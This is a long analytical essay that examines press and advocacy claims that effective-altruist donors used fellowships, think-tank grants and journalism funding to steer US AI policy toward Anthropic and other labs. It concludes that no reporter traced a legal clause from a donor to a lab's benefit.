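Bordelon found many of these placements on Horizon's own website, and none of the offices that answered him denied having a fellow. The fellows' duties are less clear. Open Philanthropy had promised on its website that they would be "drafting legislation", and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI that September. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's said his fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. The Commerce Committee had since hired its fellow, who had worked largely on the CHIPS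 and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Rounds's office did not reply.

Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the former OpenAI employee was helping with the licensing plan. The spokesperson said only that the senator made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry. This fellow was better placed than the other fellows to write a rule that suited a lab, because OpenAI's chief executive had asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for licensing five months earlier. But Bordelon did not attribute any part of the plan to the fellow.

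He also looked into how Horizon chose its fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder and director, said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", and that it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said his organisation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon's founders were still consultants for Open Philanthropy.

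Early documents raise some doubt about Levine's account. Open Philanthropy advertised the first fellowships under its own name, offering training and help in finding a host office. In a document from August 2022, it said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Levine's account could still be accurate if the consultants did all the work, but Open Philanthropy chose the programme's subject and described some of the people it hoped to attract. An effective altruism website later listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, which is evidence of where some applicants hear about it but not of whom Horizon picks.

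Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist, compared the network to one built by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and described the method as "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". He also called it "kind of hidden". That overstates the secrecy, because Horizon listed its fellows online and the Chronicle of Philanthropy article *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* named Open Philanthropy as Horizon's first funder.

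Other journalists repeated the story in stronger terms. Politico's summary had described the network as "potentially" benefiting AI companies with ties to it. Within days, a Fortune article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence and that the fellowships showed "Silicon Valley forces" trying to sway officials from the inside. Lazzaro discussed the fellowships alongside the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022.

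### Who may pay a congressional aide?

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay fellows both in Congress and in federal agencies. Lazzaro repeated the claim, as did the Washington Examiner two years later. The claim is right about agencies. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), an agency can borrow an employee from a university or qualifying non-profit for up to two years, and can extend the assignment for up to two more. A non-profit qualifies if one of its main functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency can pay all, part or none of the cost, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*.

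The act doesn't appear to cover senators' and representatives' offices, however. They aren't among the bodies listed in the regulations, such as executive agencies, the courts and the Library of Congress, although the government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch. Congress has its own, stricter rules. The Senate forbids private money for official work but makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, fellows in a programme with an outside funder may not work on issues related to that funder's interests, and the supervising senator must publicly report who pays them and how much. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) bars duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. For example, a scientist on a drug company's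 payroll could work for the Science Committee, but not on a bill that would directly benefit the company.

The ethics experts in Bordelon's article have a better case under these rules than under the 1970 act. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He also said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That is misleading, because the money came from a philanthropist who had invested in a lab, not from the lab itself. But he was right that Open Philanthropy wanted particular AI policies.

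Whether any fellow broke the Senate rule depends on how one reads it. If the rule applies only to the organisation that pays the fellow, there may be no conflict, because Horizon says it takes no policy positions. If it applies to the donor funding that organisation, the answer depends on whether wanting a policy counts as an "interest" in the way that owning shares does. A broad reading would also restrict fellows from many professional societies and campaign groups. Bordelon did not report a ruling by either ethics committee.

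David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure". He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, using an apparently independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress. The Senate's disclosure forms would not necessarily reveal such an arrangement. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined Senate forms filed up to July 2018 and noted that a fellowship programme does not have to disclose its own donors. Horizon could therefore follow the rules without Open Philanthropy's name appearing on the forms. About 14 per cent of recent reports gave no source of income, and the House required no reports. POGO also places fellows in Congress, but it publishes their stipends and has them agree not to work on issues that would benefit POGO.

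Zwetsloot's main defence was that Congress lacks technical staff and needs them partly to resist corporate lobbyists. He hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary. POGO agrees about the shortage. House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015.

### The licensing proposal from RAND

Bordelon reported that on 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at the think tank RAND and a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to several people at the Omidyar Network, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group of policy organisations. The plan was to persuade Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. He sent the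 email four weeks before Altman publicly asked for licensing.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the proposal wasn't final. The proposal still went to 40 staffers, though people in Washington do circulate drafts this way. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million the same month to study risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both grants. Hiday said the money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its work.

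The dates don't settle whether he was right. A detailed proposal had reached 40 staffers by 19 April, so work on it probably began before the grant arrived, and Alstott is unlikely to have adopted the idea to get the money. But a donor and a think tank can discuss a grant for months before announcing it.

The email proves that a researcher at a think tank with Open Philanthropy money was quietly promoting licensing in Congress. Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji inferred that experts with this backing could help lock in the largest companies' advantages. But Bordelon did not show that any lab had commissioned or even seen the proposal, or that Blumenthal and Hawley had used it for their own plan. Congress has not enacted AI licensing. Bordelon also reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing that June, which makes it harder to argue that Alstott was acting on the labs'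 wishes.

Open Philanthropy had given far more to CSET, which Matheny ran before joining the Biden White House. It gave $55 million before the centre's launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, had received several smaller grants, including one in 2020 for its researcher Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing. A CSET spokesperson said the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. A CNAS spokesperson said the think tank took no institutional positions.

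### RAND and President Biden's AI order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write the executive order on AI that Biden had issued that October. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized Politico's findings in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). He wrote that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4. That section told the government's standards agency to develop safety standards for AI and required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests.

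Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping. A RAND spokesperson later described a smaller role, saying RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six policies Alstott had recommended to a Senate panel in September 2023. The match is weak evidence on its own, because other people could have recommended the same policies, but together with the drafts it makes a good case that RAND influenced the text.

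Cruz also wrote that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies". He sent the letter less than two months before a presidential election and spent much of it accusing the Biden administration of censorship. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He didn't explain in the letter how section 4 would have protected anyone. The reporting duties he described fell on the developers of powerful models, including the labs he thought would benefit, and he didn't estimate what the duties would have cost those labs or their rivals. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

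### Fellows with company money

When Bordelon asked about Horizon, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups fund congressional technology fellows, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Politico also looked into those fellows and found that AI companies were helping to pay for them. According to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, AAAS said that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 per cent of the programme's funds. Foundations, non-profits and individuals gave the rest. Politico noted that the federal government or scientific foundations paid for most of AAAS's other technology fellowships.

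The law firm Akin Gump reported in *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) that the six fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Heinrich and Rounds. Heinrich and Rounds are therefore on both lists, each with one fellow from a programme that Open Philanthropy started and another from a programme that companies helped fund. If one of their bills contained a clause that helped OpenAI, the placements alone would not show which programme, if either, had influenced it.

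The AAAS case is a more direct conflict of interest than Horizon's, since OpenAI itself was helping to pay for Senate staff who advised on AI. AAAS also had a poor record on disclosure. POGO had checked 230 of its Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 and found at least one of the two required ethics forms for only 42 per cent. But Politico's finding, like the one about Horizon, was about who paid, and Politico did not identify anything a fellow had written to benefit a company.

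### The Washington Examiner on export controls

The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, returned to Horizon in 2025 with *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The report partly answered how much Horizon still depended on its first funder, which Zwetsloot had left open. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant.

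The Examiner focused on controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's own profiles described one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls", and another as researching them at the Commerce Department office that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the act.

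Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

The Examiner's report gives more detail than Bordelon's about what fellows worked on, but it fits the capture charge less well. Export controls could help American labs by holding back Chinese competitors, but they don't protect OpenAI from a start-up in California. The GAIN AI Act would give that start-up, like OpenAI, priority over foreign chip buyers. The Examiner mostly argued that fellows had worked on matters that effective altruists care about, which may be a reasonable complaint about donor influence even if no lab gains.

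In April 2026 the Washington Examiner tried to connect the chip controls to Anthropic in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Its reporters used freedom of information requests to show that Matheny, while in the White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 act. Buchanan later helped design the controls. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls.

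The documents are evidence of how Buchanan got the job, but they weaken the idea that a donor was paying him. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Anthropic's support for a policy already in force doesn't show that Buchanan designed it for the company. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated his opinions. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

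### Journalists and two advocacy reports

The Washington Examiner had meanwhile applied the same idea to the news media. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work at outlets such as Bloomberg, NBC News and Time. In November 2025, the Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* listed the center's donors, the largest of which was Open Philanthropy, and noted that the fellowship had grown from seven reporters in 2024 to 16 in 2025. It found that fellows wrote a lot about AI safety and regulation. Without a comparison with other reporters on the same beat, it's hard to tell whether the funding affected their coverage. The stories included some on deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which also worry many people with no connection to effective altruism.

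Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, found a clearer lapse at NBC. A Tarbell fellow there had reported on OpenAI's legal threats against its critics, including the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor, and NBC disclosed the connection only after OpenAI complained. Tarbell and Coefficient Giving said that donors had no role in coverage, and OpenAI did not dispute the reporting. Tani writes for Semafor, which had briefly taken on a fellow. He thought editors should be wary of accepting reporters funded this way, but noted that fellows had produced real scoops and had criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

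In 2025 the Examiner described the funders as tech donors "skeptical" of AI. By September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) presented the backers of groups that warn about AI as allies of Anthropic. The change in description doesn't establish why they donated.

Two conservative advocacy groups produced their own reports in 2026. The Bull Moose Project supports Trump's agenda and, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The summary of its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic. About $37.8 billion of the headline figure, or roughly 86 per cent, has been pledged but not yet given. The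 group also wrote that fellowships had "embedded" sympathetic staff in the Senate and several agencies, and presented the network as a threat to Republicans. Its complaint is more about partisanship than competition, and it is complicated by the fact that some Republican offices chose to host Horizon fellows.

The Foundation for Freedom Online is a right-leaning group that focuses mainly on speech and campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. Its 2026 publication *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* describes AI companies, safety groups, donors and subsidised journalists as a "reinforcing system" in which alarm about AI gives more power to the people who assess it. One of its main examples is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to limit the reach of Trump's posts and in 2023 joined an OpenAI committee advising on grants for public participation in AI rules. His career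 does link debates about social media with debates about AI. But OpenAI appointed him, and the example does not show a donor paying to secure a rule that benefits a lab.

### Did anyone trace a clause from donor to lab?

To complete the case, a reporter would need to connect a donor's payment to the person who wrote a particular piece of legal text, and that text to a lab that gained from it. POGO came close to doing this for the nuclear industry. In 2016 a fellow on the Senate energy committee, Benjamin Reinke, reported $60,000 in pay from the American Nuclear Society. The society lobbied for nuclear measures that became part of a large energy bill. Reinke wrote on the society's blog that he was working on the bill and some of its amendments, and Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name when the bill passed the Senate. But POGO couldn't tell which sections he had worked on, and the bill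 never became law.

None of the AI investigations completed the chain:

| Case | Donor's or company's payment | Work on a legal text | Did the text take effect? | Benefit to a lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows in Congress | Documented | General duties known, no clause identified | Unknown | Not shown |
| Alstott's licensing proposal | Grants to RAND documented | Documented | No | Not shown |
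| Section 4 of Biden's order | Grants to RAND documented | Politico reported substantial drafts | Yes, until January 2025 | Cruz asserted it without cost evidence |
| AAAS fellows | About 35 per cent from five companies | None identified | Unknown | Not shown |
| Buchanan and chip controls | Grants to CSET documented; government reimbursed his salary | Reported as a key architect | Yes | Anthropic later supported the policy |

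Section 4 comes closest to proving the charge. It links a donor's grants to RAND, a think tank that helped draft binding rules, although the work was done by RAND's own researchers and not by fellows in a government office. It doesn't prove the charge, because nobody showed that a lab benefited.

The failure to find a link doesn't prove there was none, because Congress rarely publishes who wrote a clause. POGO knew about Reinke's part in the energy bill only because he and Murkowski had mentioned it in public. Blumenthal's office chose not to say what its fellow from OpenAI was working on.

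## How are the donors tied to the AI companies?

For the charge to be true, donors would need a reason to want their grants to benefit a lab. The largest donors and the people who worked for them have had investments, board seats and close relatives at the labs, mainly at Anthropic. Several of these ties ended years ago, but critics often list them all as if they were current.

| Tie | When | Status in late 2026 |
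|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI | Three years from 2017 | Ended |
| Holden Karnofsky, head of Open Philanthropy, on OpenAI's board | 2017 to 2021 | Ended |
| Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | 2021 | In a non-profit since early 2025 |
| Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic | 2021 | Current size undisclosed |
| Jason Matheny, head of RAND, as an Anthropic trustee | 2023 | Ended in December 2023 |
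| Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy on Anthropic's board | Until May 2024 | Ended |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | Engaged by 2017 | Continuing |
| Karnofsky's job at Anthropic | From January 2025 | Continuing |

### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit a little over a year old. It expected to gain more from a partnership with OpenAI than from the research the money would pay for. Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, oversaw the lab's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and for analysis of future policy problems.

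The donor was trying to influence the lab, whereas the capture charge requires the lab to influence the donor, although regular contact can lead each to adopt the other's opinions. The grant bought no shares, and neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation owns any part of OpenAI, so they had no investment in the company to protect when Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife was now helping to run a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she was one of the directors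 who dismissed Altman, the chief executive, so her links to the donors evidently didn't make her protective of him. She left the board when he returned.

### Investors, directors and a marriage at Anthropic

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led the round, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz also attended board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to a New York Times article reposted on the online forum LessWrong (Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

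Both men had paid for work on AI risk before they invested. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a safety group. He signed the group's March 2023 open letter, which asked every lab to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would have bound Anthropic too, so the letter was a strange way to protect an investment in it. A cynic could reply that Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time and might have used the pause to catch up.

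Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested much more in Anthropic, paying about $500 million for its shares. That tie ended with FTX's bankruptcy, and its administrators sold the shares for $884 million in 2024 to repay customers (Mathews and Goldman 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). The $500 million figure for Moskovitz's stake is an estimate of its value in early 2025, not a purchase price.

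Muehlhauser had the clearest conflict of interest. He led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy while serving as a director of Anthropic, a role that gave him legal duties to the company. Anthropic said he stepped down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, while Muehlhauser cited a conflict between his board seat and Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. His resignation ended the conflict in May 2024, but he held both roles in 2023, when Open Philanthropy was paying for the Horizon fellowships and for RAND's research on AI.

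Matheny was one of the first five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023. The members had no financial interest in the company but would eventually choose a majority of its directors. He left that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, two months after President Biden signed the AI order that RAND had helped to draft. So while the head of RAND was advising the White House on rules for the most powerful models, he was also helping to oversee a company that built them. He couldn't have profited from a higher share price, but he could have known what suited Anthropic and sympathised with it.

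Two other members of that first group also had links to Open Philanthropy. Christiano had advised it, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a health charity to which Moskovitz and Tuna have given at least $200 million. The trust has since gained the power the company promised it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to offer shares to the public, the trust can appoint and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic says the current trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time. People from the donors' circle have therefore had a real say in how Anthropic is run, and this would be easier to describe as a donor network capturing a company than the reverse.

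Karnofsky's marriage is the longest-lasting tie. For about two years after Anthropic's founding, he helped run Open Philanthropy while his wife was Anthropic's president, and by his own account he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Open Philanthropy set up the Horizon fellowship during that time. Alexander Berger has been Open Philanthropy's chief executive since 2023. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, and Mathews and Goldman reported that he works on the policy that sets out which safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. Others have followed him, including Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

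These friendships and career moves are the kind of social tie that Kwak described among bank regulators. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer, which covers AI policy, discloses that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The figure is a rough measure of social closeness. It supports the idea that the donors share an outlook with people at one lab, but weakens the idea that they serve the leading labs as a group.

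### Where is Moskovitz's stake, and what is it worth?

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) valued the shares at $500 million and said the purpose was to reinvest the returns. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the New York Times that they did this so they would not personally profit from selling the stock. He declined to name the non-profit.

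In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. He wrote that the Anthropic shares made up most of the Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio and had grown in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He concluded that everyone the foundation pays, including organisations that test Anthropic's models, depends on Anthropic's success.

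The couple have not confirmed that Good Ventures holds the shares. American private foundations must publish a yearly tax return that lists their investments, so a return covering 2025 should show whether Bass is right, though it would give the shares' value at the end of 2025, not in mid-2026. It also matters who holds the shares because tax law prevents a private foundation from paying for most kinds of lobbying, while a "social welfare" non-profit may lobby without limit. Shares held by such a non-profit could finance political work much more directly.

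Bass's valuation of the stake, $7.7 billion, is easier to check and is about the right size. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, so a $500 million stake would have been about 0.83 per cent of the company. By mid-2026 the company was worth $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and 0.83 per cent of that is about $8 billion. The stake's percentage must have fallen in the meantime, because Anthropic issued new shares to raise money. Bass's figure implies a fall only to 0.80 per cent, so it may be somewhat too high. But the $500 million was itself a rounded estimate, and the New York Times also described the stake as worth billions.

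It is also out of date, because Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its last private funding round had priced the shares at about $59, and they closed at $87.64 on 23 November. A stake worth $7.7 billion at the private price would have been worth about $11.5 billion that day if the non-profit had sold none of it.

### Does the stake give the donors a motive?

A 1 per cent rise in a $7.7 billion stake in Anthropic is worth $77 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $50 million on technical AI safety research in 2024, or $63.6 million on a broader count, according to Longterm Wiki. Policy grants are counted separately, and the largest in the press investigations was the $55 million that launched the think tank CSET. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, which is 0.15 per cent of $7.7 billion. An investor with a stake that size who thought a year of lobbying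 could raise Anthropic's value by 0.15 per cent would expect to get the money back.

These numbers support the critics' claim that the stake is large enough to matter, but they date from 2026, and most of the grants that reporters examined were made from 2019 to 2023. CSET opened two years before Anthropic existed. Even in early 2025, a 1 per cent rise in the stake's value was worth only $5 million, slightly less than the grant that RAND received in April 2023 to study AI risks, and in 2023 the stake was worth less still. The investment therefore doesn't explain the grants behind the Politico stories very well. It is a more serious consideration for grants made since 2025.

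The calculation also depends on the policies making Anthropic more valuable. An expensive licence might do so by keeping out competitors. Mandatory tests that delayed Anthropic's own releases, or a limit on how fast any lab could advance, might well make it less valuable. Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and every other frontier lab should slow down. He said this as Anthropic's shares began trading, when an investor would not usually criticise the product. He risked little by saying it, however, and a slowdown imposed on every lab could keep the leading lab ahead.

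Any effect of lobbying on the share price would also be hard to see. Anthropic's stock fell 8.5 per cent on its second day of trading, which would have taken about $650 million off a $7.7 billion stake. If a state law changed the company's value by 0.15 per cent, nobody could distinguish that from ordinary price movements. A donor is therefore unlikely to be able to manage grants to raise the value of the shares, but could still have a vague reluctance to fund anything that might seriously damage the company.

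Giving up the profits answers part of the charge, because Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend any gain in the shares on themselves. But they may still want the shares to rise, since a larger endowment would let them fund more researchers, fellowships and campaigns, if they control the non-profit or it follows their wishes. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient has given away $7 billion in its whole history. At Bass's valuation, the stake could pay for all of that again.

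The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes a 2024 blog post in which Berger wrote that without the organisation's AI grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act". A donor who believes that his grants help to prevent a catastrophe may want a larger endowment more than an ordinary rich person wants another billion. So the transfer to a non-profit removes the motive of personal enrichment but leaves the motive of influence. The motive of influence is weaker evidence of capture, because a donor can use influence against the labs as well as for them.

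The donors were interested in AI risk before they made the investment. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna told Stanford University's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society that they began funding AI safety in 2015. She had spent most of her time on global health and was slower than her colleagues to feel that AI was urgent.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 explanation of its OpenAI grant bears on the policy that critics most dislike, restricting open-weight models. OpenAI had launched with a promise to distribute AI widely, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks. It said that wide distribution might turn out to be right, but that it might also be important to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse. Open Philanthropy thus described the central worry about open-weight models four years before Moskovitz bought shares in a company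 that would gain from restrictions on them.

The order of events suggests that the couple invested in Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and makes the reverse much less likely. But an investment can still make an existing belief more convenient to hold. If new evidence showed that licensing did little for safety and mainly helped Anthropic, a donor with billions in Anthropic shares might be slower to accept it than a donor with none.

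### The money still to come

Moskovitz's stake is small beside what Anthropic and its staff have promised to give away. In January 2026 the company's seven founders pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported. Soon afterwards Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion, a figure the Bull Moose Project also used in its report. By the time Anthropic went public, they were worth $112 billion.

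*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the company's other commitments and the restrictions on all of them. The values below use the share price of 23 November.

| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Founders may change their minds; most can't sell for up to a year |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for giving |
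| Company's match of employees' gifts | $49 billion | Depends on what employees pledge |
| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Many can't sell or give most shares until spring 2027 |

The total is roughly $260 billion. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, without legal force, and does not specify the recipients. Much of the money may go to malaria nets or medical research, because many of the likely donors are effective altruists and global health is one of that movement's main causes. Some critics come close to treating the whole sum as a budget for AI policy, which would be a mistake.

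Giving away most of their shares would not reduce the founders' control of the company either. A special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that each founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes as long as he or she retains 2 per cent of the shares held at the time of the offering. A founder could therefore give 98 per cent of those shares to safety groups and still help control a frontier lab. The main limit on the founders' control is the trust's power to choose most directors.

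In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic promised that none of its shares in the $74 billion Public Benefit Fund would go to lobbying or political giving in any country. That limit is meaningful, but it depends on Anthropic keeping its word. An ordinary American charity may not support candidates and may lobby only a little, but those rules don't apply to the fund because it is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this structure because it wanted flexibility about how to give.

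As worded, the promise would still allow the fund to pay for policy research, journalism or fellowships, which is most of what the press investigations were about. It doesn't apply to the founders' or employees' own gifts, or to the company's ordinary cash. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

OpenAI's shares could add a comparable sum. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that public offerings by the two labs would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners spent a tenth of this each year, that would be around $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Coefficient was on course to give $2 billion in 2026.

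Smith suggested to Berger that some people saw Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied. He said Coefficient lacked the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said it had interests in common with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired one of his colleagues, and shared notes with it.

This correctly describes who runs Coefficient. Anthropic doesn't own it or appoint its leaders, and most of its money so far came from Moskovitz's Facebook shares. But it is less convincing as an answer to worries about the future. Coefficient now also advises wealthy donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and in 2025 it directed more than $200 million of those donors' money. Transformer notes that it invites contributions from people who want to give over $250,000 a year, and thousands of Anthropic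 employees may soon be able to give that much. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much of their money would arrive.

A grantmaker in that position has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic's staff even if it owns no shares in the company. Before 2025 the main financial tie was one investor's stake, which he could move into a non-profit. If Anthropic's employees become some of the largest funders of AI safety, hundreds or thousands of donors will have financial ties to the company, many of them while still working there, and no single transfer could remove those ties.

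## Does the money shape what funded groups say and check?

A donor's shares in Anthropic can distort AI policy only if the donor's money changes what safety groups do. The money could do this without anyone giving orders. Suppose ten groups apply to a foundation. Three want to halt AI development, four want licensing, and three want labs to publish their safety tests. If the foundation funds only the last three, Congress will hear mostly about publishing safety tests, even though no group has changed its position.

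Money can also affect a group after it gets a grant. Its staff may soften a statement or drop a project with next year's application in mind, and the donor may never find out. If the grantmakers and applicants come from the same small community, they may not notice which ideas they are leaving out. Most crudely, a group could change a finding because a funder or a lab disliked it. Critics worry about this most with third-party evaluators, which test a lab's models or check its safety practices.

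Each kind of influence needs different evidence. Grant records and rejected applications can reveal selection. Establishing self-censorship usually requires someone to admit to it. Comparing the draft with the published version could show that a finding was altered.

### Which groups get funded?

People inside the AI safety movement have long criticised its donors, often for the opposite of what investors allege. Andreessen, an investor, thinks donors pay for too much alarm. Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, has argued that the movement neglected public campaigning because many members wanted to stay on good terms with the labs. Elmore has to raise money for such campaigning, so she too has an interest in the argument.

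The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is a useful test of the complaint. It lobbied Congress for licensing with evaluations by independent auditors, changes to liability law, and emergency powers for the government. Its staff had more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years, and offices accepted its edits to draft bills three times. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

CAIP's closure is hard to reconcile with the claim that donors fund safety groups in order to get licensing. CAIP called for licensing more openly than almost any other group, yet none of the field's large donors kept it running. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, backed CAIP more than once, so he probably did help pay for a licensing campaign, but that support wasn't enough to prevent the closure.

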